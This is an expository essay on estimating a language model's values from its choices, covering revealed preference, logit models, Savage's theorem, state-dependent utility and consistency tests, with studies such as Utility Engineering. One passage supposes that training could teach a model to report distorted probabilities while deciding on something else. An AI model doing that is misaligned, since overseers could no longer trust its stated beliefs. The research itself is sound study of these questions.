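# Inferring a language model's values from its choices: revealed preference and assumed probabilities

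## What are the two ways of inferring a model's values from its choices?

Researchers estimate a language model's values by giving it options, recording what it picks, and fitting numbers to the picks so that favoured options get higher numbers. Economists have long done the same with shoppers and investors. This is useful for language models because people now give them decisions about loans, savings and medical care, usually without saying how to weigh one bad result against another. A model's description of its own values is just another output, and it may not match what the model does.

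In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave patient records to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout and asked them to diagnose illness, judge the patient healthy or defer. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The prompt describes the patient and asks the model to state on one line whether it can decide, and on the next what it would decide if it had to. A "no" on the first line counts as a deferral.

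A model that diagnoses illness on thin evidence may treat a missed illness as far worse than a false alarm. Or it may treat the two errors as equally bad but assign illness a higher probability than the evidence warrants. Either could produce the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone doesn't show how the model weighs the errors. The two methods of inference differ in how they handle this ambiguity.

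### Preferences, utilities and lotteries

A preference is a comparison between options, so preferring deferral to a false alarm means taking deferral as more choice-worthy. A utility function represents a set of such comparisons by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. In the diagnosis case, the numbers might be 0 for a correct diagnosis, −0.5 for a deferral, −1 for a false alarm and −4 for a missed illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that such numbers exist for any finite set of options exactly when the preferences cover every pair and contain no cycles.

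A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices between gambles, because many sets of utilities fit the same ranking and can imply different choices. For example, suppose one gamble has two equally likely outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has two equally likely outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average utility, 3 compared with 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 compared with 3.

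Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got around this by using lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have stated probabilities. In the encyclopedia's example, a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until it seems as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This sum is the lottery's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

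The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok lands at 4, and the preferences are the same. Utility is like temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different sizes of degree. Changing the scale doesn't change the ratio of one gap to another, so the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok on both scales.

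Likewise, in the diagnosis case, a utility of −4 for a missed illness means nothing by itself. The cost ratio is meaningful because it compares two gaps in utility. If a missed illness lies four times as far below a correct diagnosis as a false alarm does, the cost ratio is 4. A cost ratio of 4 in one model and 2 in another is a real difference between them, although their choices can't show whether one assigns a miss a lower utility than the other in absolute terms.

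Someone choosing between lotteries may be told the odds, but someone making a decision from a patient's record has to supply their own probability of illness. A subjective probability, or belief, is how likely an agent takes a state of the world to be, as shown by its actions. Someone who can win the same prize by betting on heads or on tails, and bets on heads, acts as if heads were more likely, provided the prize is worth the same to them however the coin lands. Leonard Savage built a general theory on this idea in 1954. He proved that if preferences over a rich enough set of acts obey his axioms, they fix a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to its zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that these probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, a caution that applies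 at least as strongly to a language model.

The earlier utilities, combined with a belief about how likely the patient is to be ill, determine the best decision. Suppose the model assigns illness a probability of 0.2. Diagnosing illness risks a false alarm, so its expected utility is 0.8 × −1 = −0.8. Diagnosing health risks a miss, so its expected utility is 0.2 × −4 = −0.8. Deferring has a utility of −0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, so it is the best choice.

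### What noisy choices add

Real choices are less tidy. Ask a model the same question ten times, or swap the order of the options, and the answers may differ. The random utility model accommodates this. Each option *a* has a steady value V(a), random noise shifts that value up or down on each occasion, and the agent picks whichever option then comes out highest. If the noise follows one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing *a* takes what economists call the logit form:

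P(a) = exp(V(a)) / Σ exp(V(b)), where the sum runs over every option *b* on offer, *a* included.

With the expected utilities just worked out, −0.8 for each diagnosis and −0.5 for deferring, the formula gives a 30% chance of each diagnosis and a 40% chance of deferring. An agent without noise would always defer.

With two options, the formula predicts a 50–50 split if their values are equal, about 73–27 if the values differ by 1, and about 88–12 if they differ by 2. It is more useful in reverse, for estimating values from choices. If a model prefers deferral to a diagnosis of health in 73 runs out of 100, the estimated gap between their values is about 1. Inconsistent choices help to measure the strength of a preference, because an agent wavers most between options that it values almost equally. If the model picks deferral in all 100 runs, the analyst can conclude only that the gap is large.

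The logit measures preferences in units of noise, because doubling both the values and the noise leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A model that answers erratically on all questions will therefore look like a model with weak preferences. Yamin and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing the noise at 1 and reporting only ratios of costs, which the doubling doesn't change.

The logit formula is a convenient guess about unseen noise when applied to people, but it can be exact for language models. A model produces text in units called tokens. It gives every possible next token an internal score, or logit, and a standard rule converts these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that when a model answers with a single token, such as "A" or "B", this rule is the logit formula. The scores correspond to the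 values, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, corresponds to the size of the noise. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from models with public weights. For closed models, they sample many answers and fit the values, as one would with human subjects. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model gives its top-scoring answer every time, so the sampled choices preserve only the ranking.

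The match is exact only for these one-token answers. When a model writes out its reasoning before it decides, the logit is again an assumption about the final choice. Even where the match is exact, the scores may not behave like stable values. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it.

### The two methods

The choice-only method uses the options and the model's picks to estimate only V, one number per option. The best-known application to language models is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question with the options in both orders, counted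 the answers, and fitted an average utility and a spread to each state. Their noise follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel (a Thurstonian model), but the logic is the same. The fitting procedure uses no information about what the models believe.

When the model takes an option's outcome as certain, the option's value is the utility of that outcome. The diagnosis case is harder because the outcomes are uncertain. The choice-only method can show that, for a given record, the value of deferral is 0.3 higher than that of either diagnosis. It can't show how much of that difference comes from the likelihood of illness and how much from how bad it would be to miss one.

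The assumed-probability method opens V up. For each record it takes in a probability of illness *p* as well as the model's decision, and it writes the value of each action as an expected utility:

- diagnose illness: V = −(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- diagnose health: V = −p × cost of a miss
- defer: V = −cost of a deferral

The analyst then searches for the three costs that make the observed decisions most probable under the logit formula. This requires a value for *p*, because different costs, paired with different beliefs, can produce the same choice. Yamin and colleagues ask the model in a separate conversation how probable the condition is, and use the reply as a stand-in for the belief behind the decision.

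| | Choice-only method | Assumed-probability method |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Options and picks | Options, picks, and a probability for each relevant state |
| Assumes | A form for the noise | A form for the noise, and a model that acts on the supplied probabilities |
| Gives out | One value per option | Utilities of outcomes, usually as ratios |
| In the diagnosis case | How far deferral stands above a diagnosis on this record | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm |
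| Effect of an unknown belief | Stays mixed into the option's value | Distorts the cost ratio if the supplied probability is wrong |

The assumed-probability method gives the more useful answer, since a hospital would want to know the cost ratio and has little use for the value of deferring on one particular record. But that answer depends on the probabilities the analyst assumes. If a model acts as though illness were likely and the analyst assumes a low probability, the analyst will wrongly attribute the model's many diagnoses of illness to a strong aversion to misses.

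### Three things called a model's probability

Much depends, then, on what counts as the model's probability, and the literature uses the word for at least three things.

The token probability is the chance that the model produces a given piece of text next. The reported probability is the number the model gives when someone asks how likely something is. The belief, or subjective probability, is the likelihood that, together with the model's utilities, explains what it does. These can differ even for a single patient. A model might reply 0.3 when asked how likely the patient is to be ill, yet put a token probability of 0.95 on "Yes" when asked for a diagnosis. The two numbers can be consistent. If the model treats a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm, a 30% chance of illness is enough reason to say yes, and the 0.95 measures how reliably it says so. The token probability is a *choice*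 probability, the left-hand side of the logit formula. Using it as *p* would treat the decision as evidence for the belief that is meant to explain the decision.

Token probabilities are also unsteady as measures of confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to factual questions and scored the same answers after different prompts. The average token score was 0.732 after the original prompt, which also asked for a confidence rating, but 0.149 after the question alone.

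Reported probabilities look more like beliefs, since they concern the patient and not the next word. Yet a model may produce the number in a way that has little to do with how it decides. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate symbols for the reported and subjective probabilities, and leaves whether they match to be tested by experiment. Training could, for instance, teach a model to report distorted probabilities while basing its decisions on something else.

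There is decent evidence that something like a belief guides a language model's choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of four models on multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain, which is similar to deferring. Confidence computed from token probabilities and confidence the model stated in words both predicted when it would abstain, and each added information the other lacked. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, abstentions fell when the researchers raised the internal confidence signal and rose when they lowered it. They also decoded the activity inside the network just before the answer and found a richer signal that both measures captured only in part.

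Both methods study choices that a model's beliefs help to produce, but the assumed-probability method also requires the beliefs themselves. An analyst can look up token probabilities where the developer exposes them, and can always ask the model for a number, but has to infer its beliefs from behaviour that also depends on its utilities.

### Two senses of "revealed preference"

Paul Samuelson introduced the term "revealed preference" in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a price change had left that consumer better off. His consumers chose among bundles of goods within a budget. Language models fit this setup only loosely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that tests on models have to treat the prompt as something like the budget and the generated text as something like the purchase.

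In Samuelson's sense, a revealed preference is inferred from choices alone. Some recent work on language models uses the phrase more broadly. The "revealed preferences" in Yamin and colleagues' study of alignment and steering are cost ratios fitted to both decisions and reported probabilities, so they belong to the assumed-probability method. Mazeika and colleagues use only choices, but they describe their method as eliciting "stated preferences" because their prompt asks outright which outcome the model would prefer. Two papers that both report a model's revealed preferences may therefore have measured different things. Readers can tell by checking whether the method used supplied probabilities.

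## Why do choices alone not separate wants from beliefs?

Suppose the model may not defer and has to call each patient ill or healthy. If it gives illness a probability of *p* and keeps its expected cost as low as possible, it diagnoses illness when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

As the signs of illness get stronger from one patient to the next, *p* rises until the two sides are equal, and there the model switches from one diagnosis to the other. Rearranging gives the cost ratio at the switching point:

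cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = (1 − p) ÷ p

An analyst can find the switching point by observing the model's choices. Suppose the model switches at patients whose true risk is 20%, meaning one in five of them turns out to be ill. But the formula uses the risk the model assigned to them, which may be different.

| Probability of illness the model assigns | Cost ratio | What the model is like |
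|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | Underrates the risk, but treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm |
| 0.20 | 4 | Judges the risk correctly and treats a miss as four times worse |
| 0.50 | 1 | Exaggerates the risk and treats the two errors as equally bad |

The behaviour is the same in all three rows, and more records would not show which row is right. A model could overstate the odds of illness fourfold for every patient, so that odds of 1 to 4 become even, and treat the two errors as equally bad. It would then make the same diagnosis on every record as a model with accurate beliefs and a cost ratio of 4.

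Noise in the choices doesn't separate wants from beliefs either. How often the model switches between the two diagnoses on a record gives the gap in value between them. But the model's belief about each record is unknown, and so is how bad it considers each of the two possible misdiagnoses, so there are always more unknowns than measurements.

### The rescaling argument

The same freedom exists with any number of options and any number of states, a state being a way the world might be, such as the patient's being ill. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state *s*, and u(a,s) the utility of option *a* in that state. The expected utility of *a* is the sum of p(s) × u(a,s) over all the states. Now pick any other positive probabilities q(s) that add up to 1, and replace each utility u(a,s) with u(a,s) × p(s)/q(s). The new expected utility is

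Σ q(s) × u(a,s) × p(s)/q(s) = Σ p(s) × u(a,s)

because q(s) cancels in every term. Every option keeps its expected utility exactly, so the agent makes the same choices, and makes them equally often if it is noisy.

Suppose the model assigns a patient a 0.20 risk of illness, with a loss of 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Either diagnosis then has an expected loss of 0.8. If we change the belief to 0.50, we can keep both expected losses at 0.8 by changing the loss for a miss to 4 × 0.2/0.5 = 1.6 and the loss for a false alarm to 1 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The ratio of the two losses has fallen from 4 to 1, but the expected losses are the same. If deferring has a loss of 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, its expected loss is also unchanged, because it is 0.5 under any belief.

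### How Savage got a unique probability

This is compatible with Savage's theorem, which derives a single set of probabilities from preferences. The rescaling does not affect that result because the theorem requires much more than a collection of diagnoses.

Separating wants from beliefs this way requires a very rich set of choices. The agent must rank every way of attaching outcomes to states, including bets that no one would ever offer, and it must be possible to divide the world into events as unlikely as one likes, for instance by long runs of coin tosses. Some outcomes must also be worth the same to the agent in every state. If £100 is such an outcome, someone who would rather win it if a patient is ill than if the patient is healthy must think illness more likely. Comparing the bet on illness with bets on coin tosses narrows the probability down further.

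Savage used two of his postulates to try to ensure that an outcome has the same value whichever event brings it about. His third postulate requires an agent who prefers one outcome to another to keep that preference whichever event brings the outcome about. His fourth requires an agent who would rather bet on one event than on another to do so whatever the prize.

Good sense requires neither. Aumann's (1987) *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* sketched the best-known counterexample, and Baccelli's (2015) *Do bets reveal beliefs?* worked it out in numbers. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two equally likely. If she lives, a sum of *x* is worth *x* to him. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and the same sum will be worth only √x. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a one-in-ten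 chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100, he bets on the one-in-ten event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 beats 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of 9, he bets on her death, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 beats 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His preference between the two bets reverses as the prize changes, even though his beliefs stay the same.

This violates the fourth postulate, so an analyst could at least notice that something is wrong. But suppose instead that every pound will be worth exactly half as much to Mr Smith if his wife dies. He still thinks her chances are even, but he bets as though she had a 2/3 chance of living. He obeys all of Savage's postulates, so the analyst would see nothing wrong. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the postulates concern only preferences. They can't exclude the rescaled utilities, because rescaling the utilities and adjusting the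 probabilities to match leaves every preference unchanged.

The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made the same point with two currencies, in an example that Baccelli retells. One unit of the second currency is worth one unit of the first if a certain event happens, and two units if it doesn't. From the same person's preferences, an analyst infers a probability of 1/2 for the event if they assume that the first currency's value doesn't depend on whether the event happens, and 1/3 if they assume this of the second.

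Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that utility does not vary with the state. The economist Edi Karni concludes in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that even if an agent has probabilities in mind and obeys the axioms, no choice could test whether those probabilities match Savage's.

### Why a diagnosis breaks the condition

Economists call a utility state-dependent when the same outcome is worth more in one state than in another. For example, being sent home without treatment is harmless to a healthy patient but may kill an ill one.

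The analyst could try writing the state into the outcome, so that "sent home" becomes "sent home while ill". That outcome has the same value wherever it occurs, as the condition on values requires. But it can occur only when the patient is ill, which violates the condition on choices, because Savage's theorem needs the agent to also rank options that would give this outcome to healthy patients.

In 1961, Jacques Drèze found a way to separate wants from beliefs for agents who can influence which state occurs. Baccelli explains why this works. The rescaling multiplies the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). If the agent's probabilities differ between options, a different set of beliefs will generally require different multipliers for different options, so no single set of utilities will fit them all. With two states, two options that give the agent different probabilities are enough, provided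 that the state's effect on utility does not depend on the option. A model that chooses treatments might meet these conditions, but a model that labels a patient's record does not, because its answer has no effect on whether the patient is already ill.

Baccelli shows that the choices of some agents without any such influence also reveal more than the choices of Savage's agents do. One kind of agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable of them, so it too uses different probabilities for different options. The assumed-probability method, however, treats a language model as an agent that maximises expected utility with one fixed set of probabilities, and the choices of such an agent still don't separate its wants from its beliefs.

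Karni and David Schmeidler recovered a unique probability while letting utility vary with the state in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*. Their method relies on preferences between hypothetical options that the agent could never choose. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) shows that a related system, by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind, does not guarantee a unique probability, because the analyst has to start by picking an arbitrary one. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices. Ramsey and later authors designed questions that separate probability from utility, but only by assuming something about what the agent doesn't care about.

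### If the agent may also make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses sensibly given its beliefs, but a language model might not. It might assign a patient a 0.20 risk of illness, weigh the two errors equally, and still diagnose illness because of a habit from training.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this more general problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores actions much as a utility function scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation could not infer the reward function from that alone, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour. An assistant that acts on a reward function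 inferred this way could do at least half as badly as the worst possible.

The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find absurd explanations among the shortest. Applied to the model that switches at a 20% risk, these would be:

- The model wants nothing and just follows its rule.
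- The model wants only to give the answers that it gives, and always succeeds.
- The model wants to avoid giving those answers, and always picks the worst option available.

The proof starts with any program that reproduces the behaviour using a reward function and a planner. A few extra lines can turn that program's output into any of the three explanations above, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest possible explanation. Adding a line or two can also produce an explanation with the opposite of the true goals. The added code flips the sign of every reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it receives, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the difficulty remains when running time is counted as well as length.

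They also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. They point out that human biases take a lot of detail to describe, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for inferring goals from behaviour. These are good reasons to think the true explanation is complicated, but it could still be the shortest one available, since human behaviour is complicated too. The explanation with reversed goals is harder to dismiss. Even if the true explanation were shorter, it would be shorter by only a line or two of code, and a difference that small can depend on the programming language.

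### Do modest extra assumptions help?

People can work out what others want, usually without much trouble. Armstrong acknowledges this in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* and grants that his result can look like a theoretical curiosity. He and Mindermann answer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and which mistakes are normal, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. This is plausible for people judging people, but it is less clear that the same assumptions suit a language model, whose mistakes can be quite unlike ours.

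In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from agents' paths through a simple grid. They could do this because they had specified in advance which mistakes the agents might make, namely holding false beliefs and giving in to nearby temptations. Even then, a few actions often fit several explanations.

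In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether looser assumptions would be enough. Their simulated agents moved around a grid, collecting rewards and avoiding penalties. One overconfident agent underestimated its chance of slipping, so it took a short path beside a large penalty. An observer who assumed its beliefs were accurate would conclude that it hardly minded the penalty. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning. In one version they provided the true rewards for some of the tasks, and in the other they assumed that the agents planned nearly optimally.

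Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network was an imprecise planner, and this reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. The result counts against the networks of 2019 more than against the assumptions. Correct assumptions do seem to matter a great deal. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that an observer who correctly models an agent's irrationality can learn more about the agent's goals because of it, while one who wrongly assumes rationality can end up worse off than with no observations.

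Assuming that the model is nearly rational rules out the reversed goals and the explanation that it always picks the worst option. The other two absurd explanations survive, because a model that wants nothing can't fall short of its goals, and one that wants only to give the answers it gives always succeeds. The assumption also doesn't rule out any row of the table, because the model in each row acts perfectly rationally on its own beliefs.

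Using tasks with known rewards is more promising. We could tell the model to weigh both errors equally and see where it switches. If it still switched at patients with a true risk of 20%, we would infer that it believes their risk is 50%, and could use that belief to interpret its choices in the original task. This works only if the model adopts the weights we give it and holds the same beliefs in both tasks. Yamin and colleagues found that models struggle to adopt a cost function from a prompt, and Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that even a person plans the same way across tasks.

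The decision process itself is another source of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have gathered from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. To use that evidence, we would have to know which part of her reasoning represented the chance of winning. Researchers can look for such a part inside a language model. However, the signal they raised and lowered inside Gemma 3 27B tracked the model's confidence in its own answers, and finding one that represents a patient's risk would be a separate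 task.

### Measuring beliefs instead of assuming them

Economists usually deal with unknown beliefs by assuming that people's beliefs are correct given their information. They call this assumption rational expectations. In the diagnosis case, it means using the true risk of 20%, which gives a cost ratio of 4.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, criticises economists' habit of assuming what people believe in order to infer what they want from their choices. People form expectations from limited data, just as economists do, and they can't see how their own lives or anyone else's would have gone after a different decision. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so teenagers deciding how long to stay in school are unlikely to know.

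A wrong assumption about people's beliefs can badly distort conclusions about what they want. Some studies of college choice assume that students ignore their own ability when forecasting their earnings, while others assume that students account for it correctly. Manski shows that if students ignore ability, an economist who assumes they account for it may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all.

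Manski's other example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign of fairness. But with $10 to divide, a purely selfish proposer would also offer half if he thought the chance of acceptance rose steadily from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty for an offer of the full $10. Offering $5 would earn him $2.50 on average (a 50% chance of keeping $5), while offering $4 or $6 would earn him $2.40. Manski combines two sets of preferences, one selfish and one strongly fair-minded, with three sets of beliefs, and four of the six combinations lead to an even split.

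His remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. Yamin and colleagues do the same with language models.

Many economists objected that one should believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for evidence for this rule and found little, mainly a 1946 critique of interviews with businessmen and some studies from the 1950s and 1960s in which households' verbal assessments of their finances predicted their purchases poorly. Those studies did not ask for probabilities. In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster did, and he found that people's stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers about whether they intended to buy it.

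Other sceptics expected people to refuse such questions, or to answer only 0, 50 or 100%. In the surveys that Manski and others ran, people answered as readily as they did ordinary attitude questions and used the whole scale, mostly rounding to the nearest 5%. The psychologist Alf Zimmer objected that people think about uncertainty in words, not numbers. Manski replies that most subjects in one study preferred words, but nearly all would give numbers when the situation called for it.

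That reply is weaker than the others. People can willingly give a number that played no part in their decision, and for most of his article Manski assumes that the numbers people give reflect their beliefs. He has good evidence that asking people is practical, and he argues convincingly that assuming correct beliefs is worse than it looks. But neither point shows that the reported probability is the one behind the choice, and the cost ratio depends on that.

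## How are utilities recovered without assigning any probabilities?

An analyst who distrusts a model's reported probabilities can infer its utilities without them, but should check that its choices fit some utility function. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no ranking to recover. Economists have an exact test of whether a shopper's choices fit a utility function, and researchers have tried it on language models.

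### Testing a shopper for consistency

Suppose an agent buys two goods. At prices (1,2), where the first good costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, it buys the bundle (2,4), meaning 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. At prices (2,1), it buys (4,2).

| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

At prices (1,2) the agent chose (2,4), though it could have taken (4,2) and had 2 left over to buy more. If it likes having more, it must strictly prefer (2,4) to (4,2). At prices (2,1), by the same reasoning, it strictly prefers (4,2) to (2,4), and no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

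The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. Bundle *x* is revealed preferred to bundle *y* if the agent bought *x* when it could have afforded *y*, or if a chain of such purchases connects *x* to *y*. In that case, the axiom requires that *x* cost at least as much as *y* when the agent bought *y*.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is all one needs to check. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the theorem: a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function, with more always better and diminishing returns, makes every purchase the best one affordable. The link between the two is a list of numbers. Each purchase *t* gets a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which is roughly what one more unit of money is worth to the agent at that point. For every pair of purchases, the numbers must satisfy

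u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle *s* − cost of bundle *t*, both at the prices of *t*)

In the example, let purchase 1 be (2,4) and purchase 2 be (4,2). The inequalities become u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

When the inequalities have a solution, they usually have many, so the test shows that a utility function exists without identifying a unique one. Andrews points out that if a model passes, no further test of the same data can show that it is irrational in this way. He also stresses that a model can be perfectly consistent in pursuing terrible goals.

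A pass-or-fail test treats a one-penny inconsistency the same as a large one, so Afriat proposed the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). The analyst multiplies every budget by the same factor to determine what the agent could have afforded, and finds the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. With a factor of 0.9, the agent in the example has 9 to spend, so the rejected bundle at 8 is still affordable and the contradiction remains. It disappears once the factor falls to 0.8, so the index is 0.8. A fully consistent agent scores 1.

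An inconsistent agent can also score 1. Suppose the prices (1,2) are changed to (1,1), so that both bundles cost 6, and the agent still buys (2,4). That purchase shows only that (2,4) is at least as good as (4,2), but the purchase at (2,1) still shows that (4,2) is strictly better, so the choices violate GARP. Any cut in the budget, however small, makes (4,2) unaffordable at prices (1,1) and removes the contradiction. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget.

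Another family of measures is based on how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the original example, a trader could buy each bundle where it costs 8 and sell it to the agent where it costs 10, for a total gain of 4. These measures are above zero exactly when GARP fails, but a small change in what the agent buys can change them abruptly.

Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets of this kind in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). The tasks covered risk, payments over time, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, the average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people score in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and even then the result was weaker than it sounds, because each task had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which left few chances for choices to contradict each other.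 An agent that always spends half its money on each good would score a perfect 1, because that rule maximises the product of the two quantities. A high score can therefore come from a rule of thumb that has little to do with the goods on offer.

### From bundles to sentences

Afriat's test requires prices and quantities, which many outcomes relevant to a language model's values don't have. *Utility Engineering* requires only a sentence describing each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues wrote descriptions of outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

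The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the team asked each model about 8,965 of them, roughly 7%. They began with a random set of pairs and fitted a first set of utilities. They then looked for pairs whose utilities seemed close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, asked about those, and fitted the utilities again. They focused on close pairs because a model's answer is easy to predict when the utilities are far apart, so asking adds little information. The model answered each question 20 times, ten with each outcome listed first.

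In the Thurstonian model that they fitted, the utility of outcome *x* on each occasion is a draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The higher draw wins, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. If a model picks *x* 84% of the time, the two means are one such standard deviation apart, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. The means are two standard deviations apart if it picks *x* 98% of the time, and equal if it picks *x* half the time.

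Suppose *x* has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and *y* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the model picks *x* 84% of the time. If both standard deviations double, the gap in means is half as large as the noise, and the share falls to 69%. When a model chooses inconsistently between two outcomes, their mean utilities may therefore be close, or at least one of the utilities may vary widely. Comparisons with other outcomes help to distinguish these cases. They also help when a model picks *x* all 20 times, because outcomes that lie between *x* and *y* can be used to estimate the gap between them.

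Models' choices often depend on the order of the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Their evidence is that utilities predict the remaining choices much better when fitted to the average of both orders.

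Averaging is sensible, but better predictions don't show that the model is indifferent. A model might mildly prefer the car but have a stronger tendency to answer "A". It would also answer "A" in both orders, and averaging would improve the fit by cancelling that tendency. An even split therefore shows only that any preference was too weak to overcome the effect of position.

### How well the utilities fit

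Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs of outcomes they had held back from the fitting. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of these pairs. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on answers chosen by coin flip, and accuracy was 50.3%, so the procedure evidently doesn't find order in random choices. Across models, accuracy rose with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

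Larger models' preferences also formed cycles less often. In a cycle, the model prefers outcome *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The paper puts the chance of a cycle below 1% in the largest models, although its figure for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%. The chance for the coin flips is about 33%.

Next the researchers looked for the utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activity produced by reading its description. In the small model Llama 3.2 1B, the probes predicted choices little better than chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. So the larger network contains information about how it will rank an outcome, in a form that is easy to extract. A probe can't show that the network uses this information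 to choose. Showing that would take an intervention like the one on Gemma 3 27B's confidence signal.

There is some evidence that the utilities also predict behaviour outside choices between "A" and "B". The team asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and separately estimated their utilities for saving each painting. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance with many paintings to choose from. However, the fire was hypothetical, as were the original comparisons.

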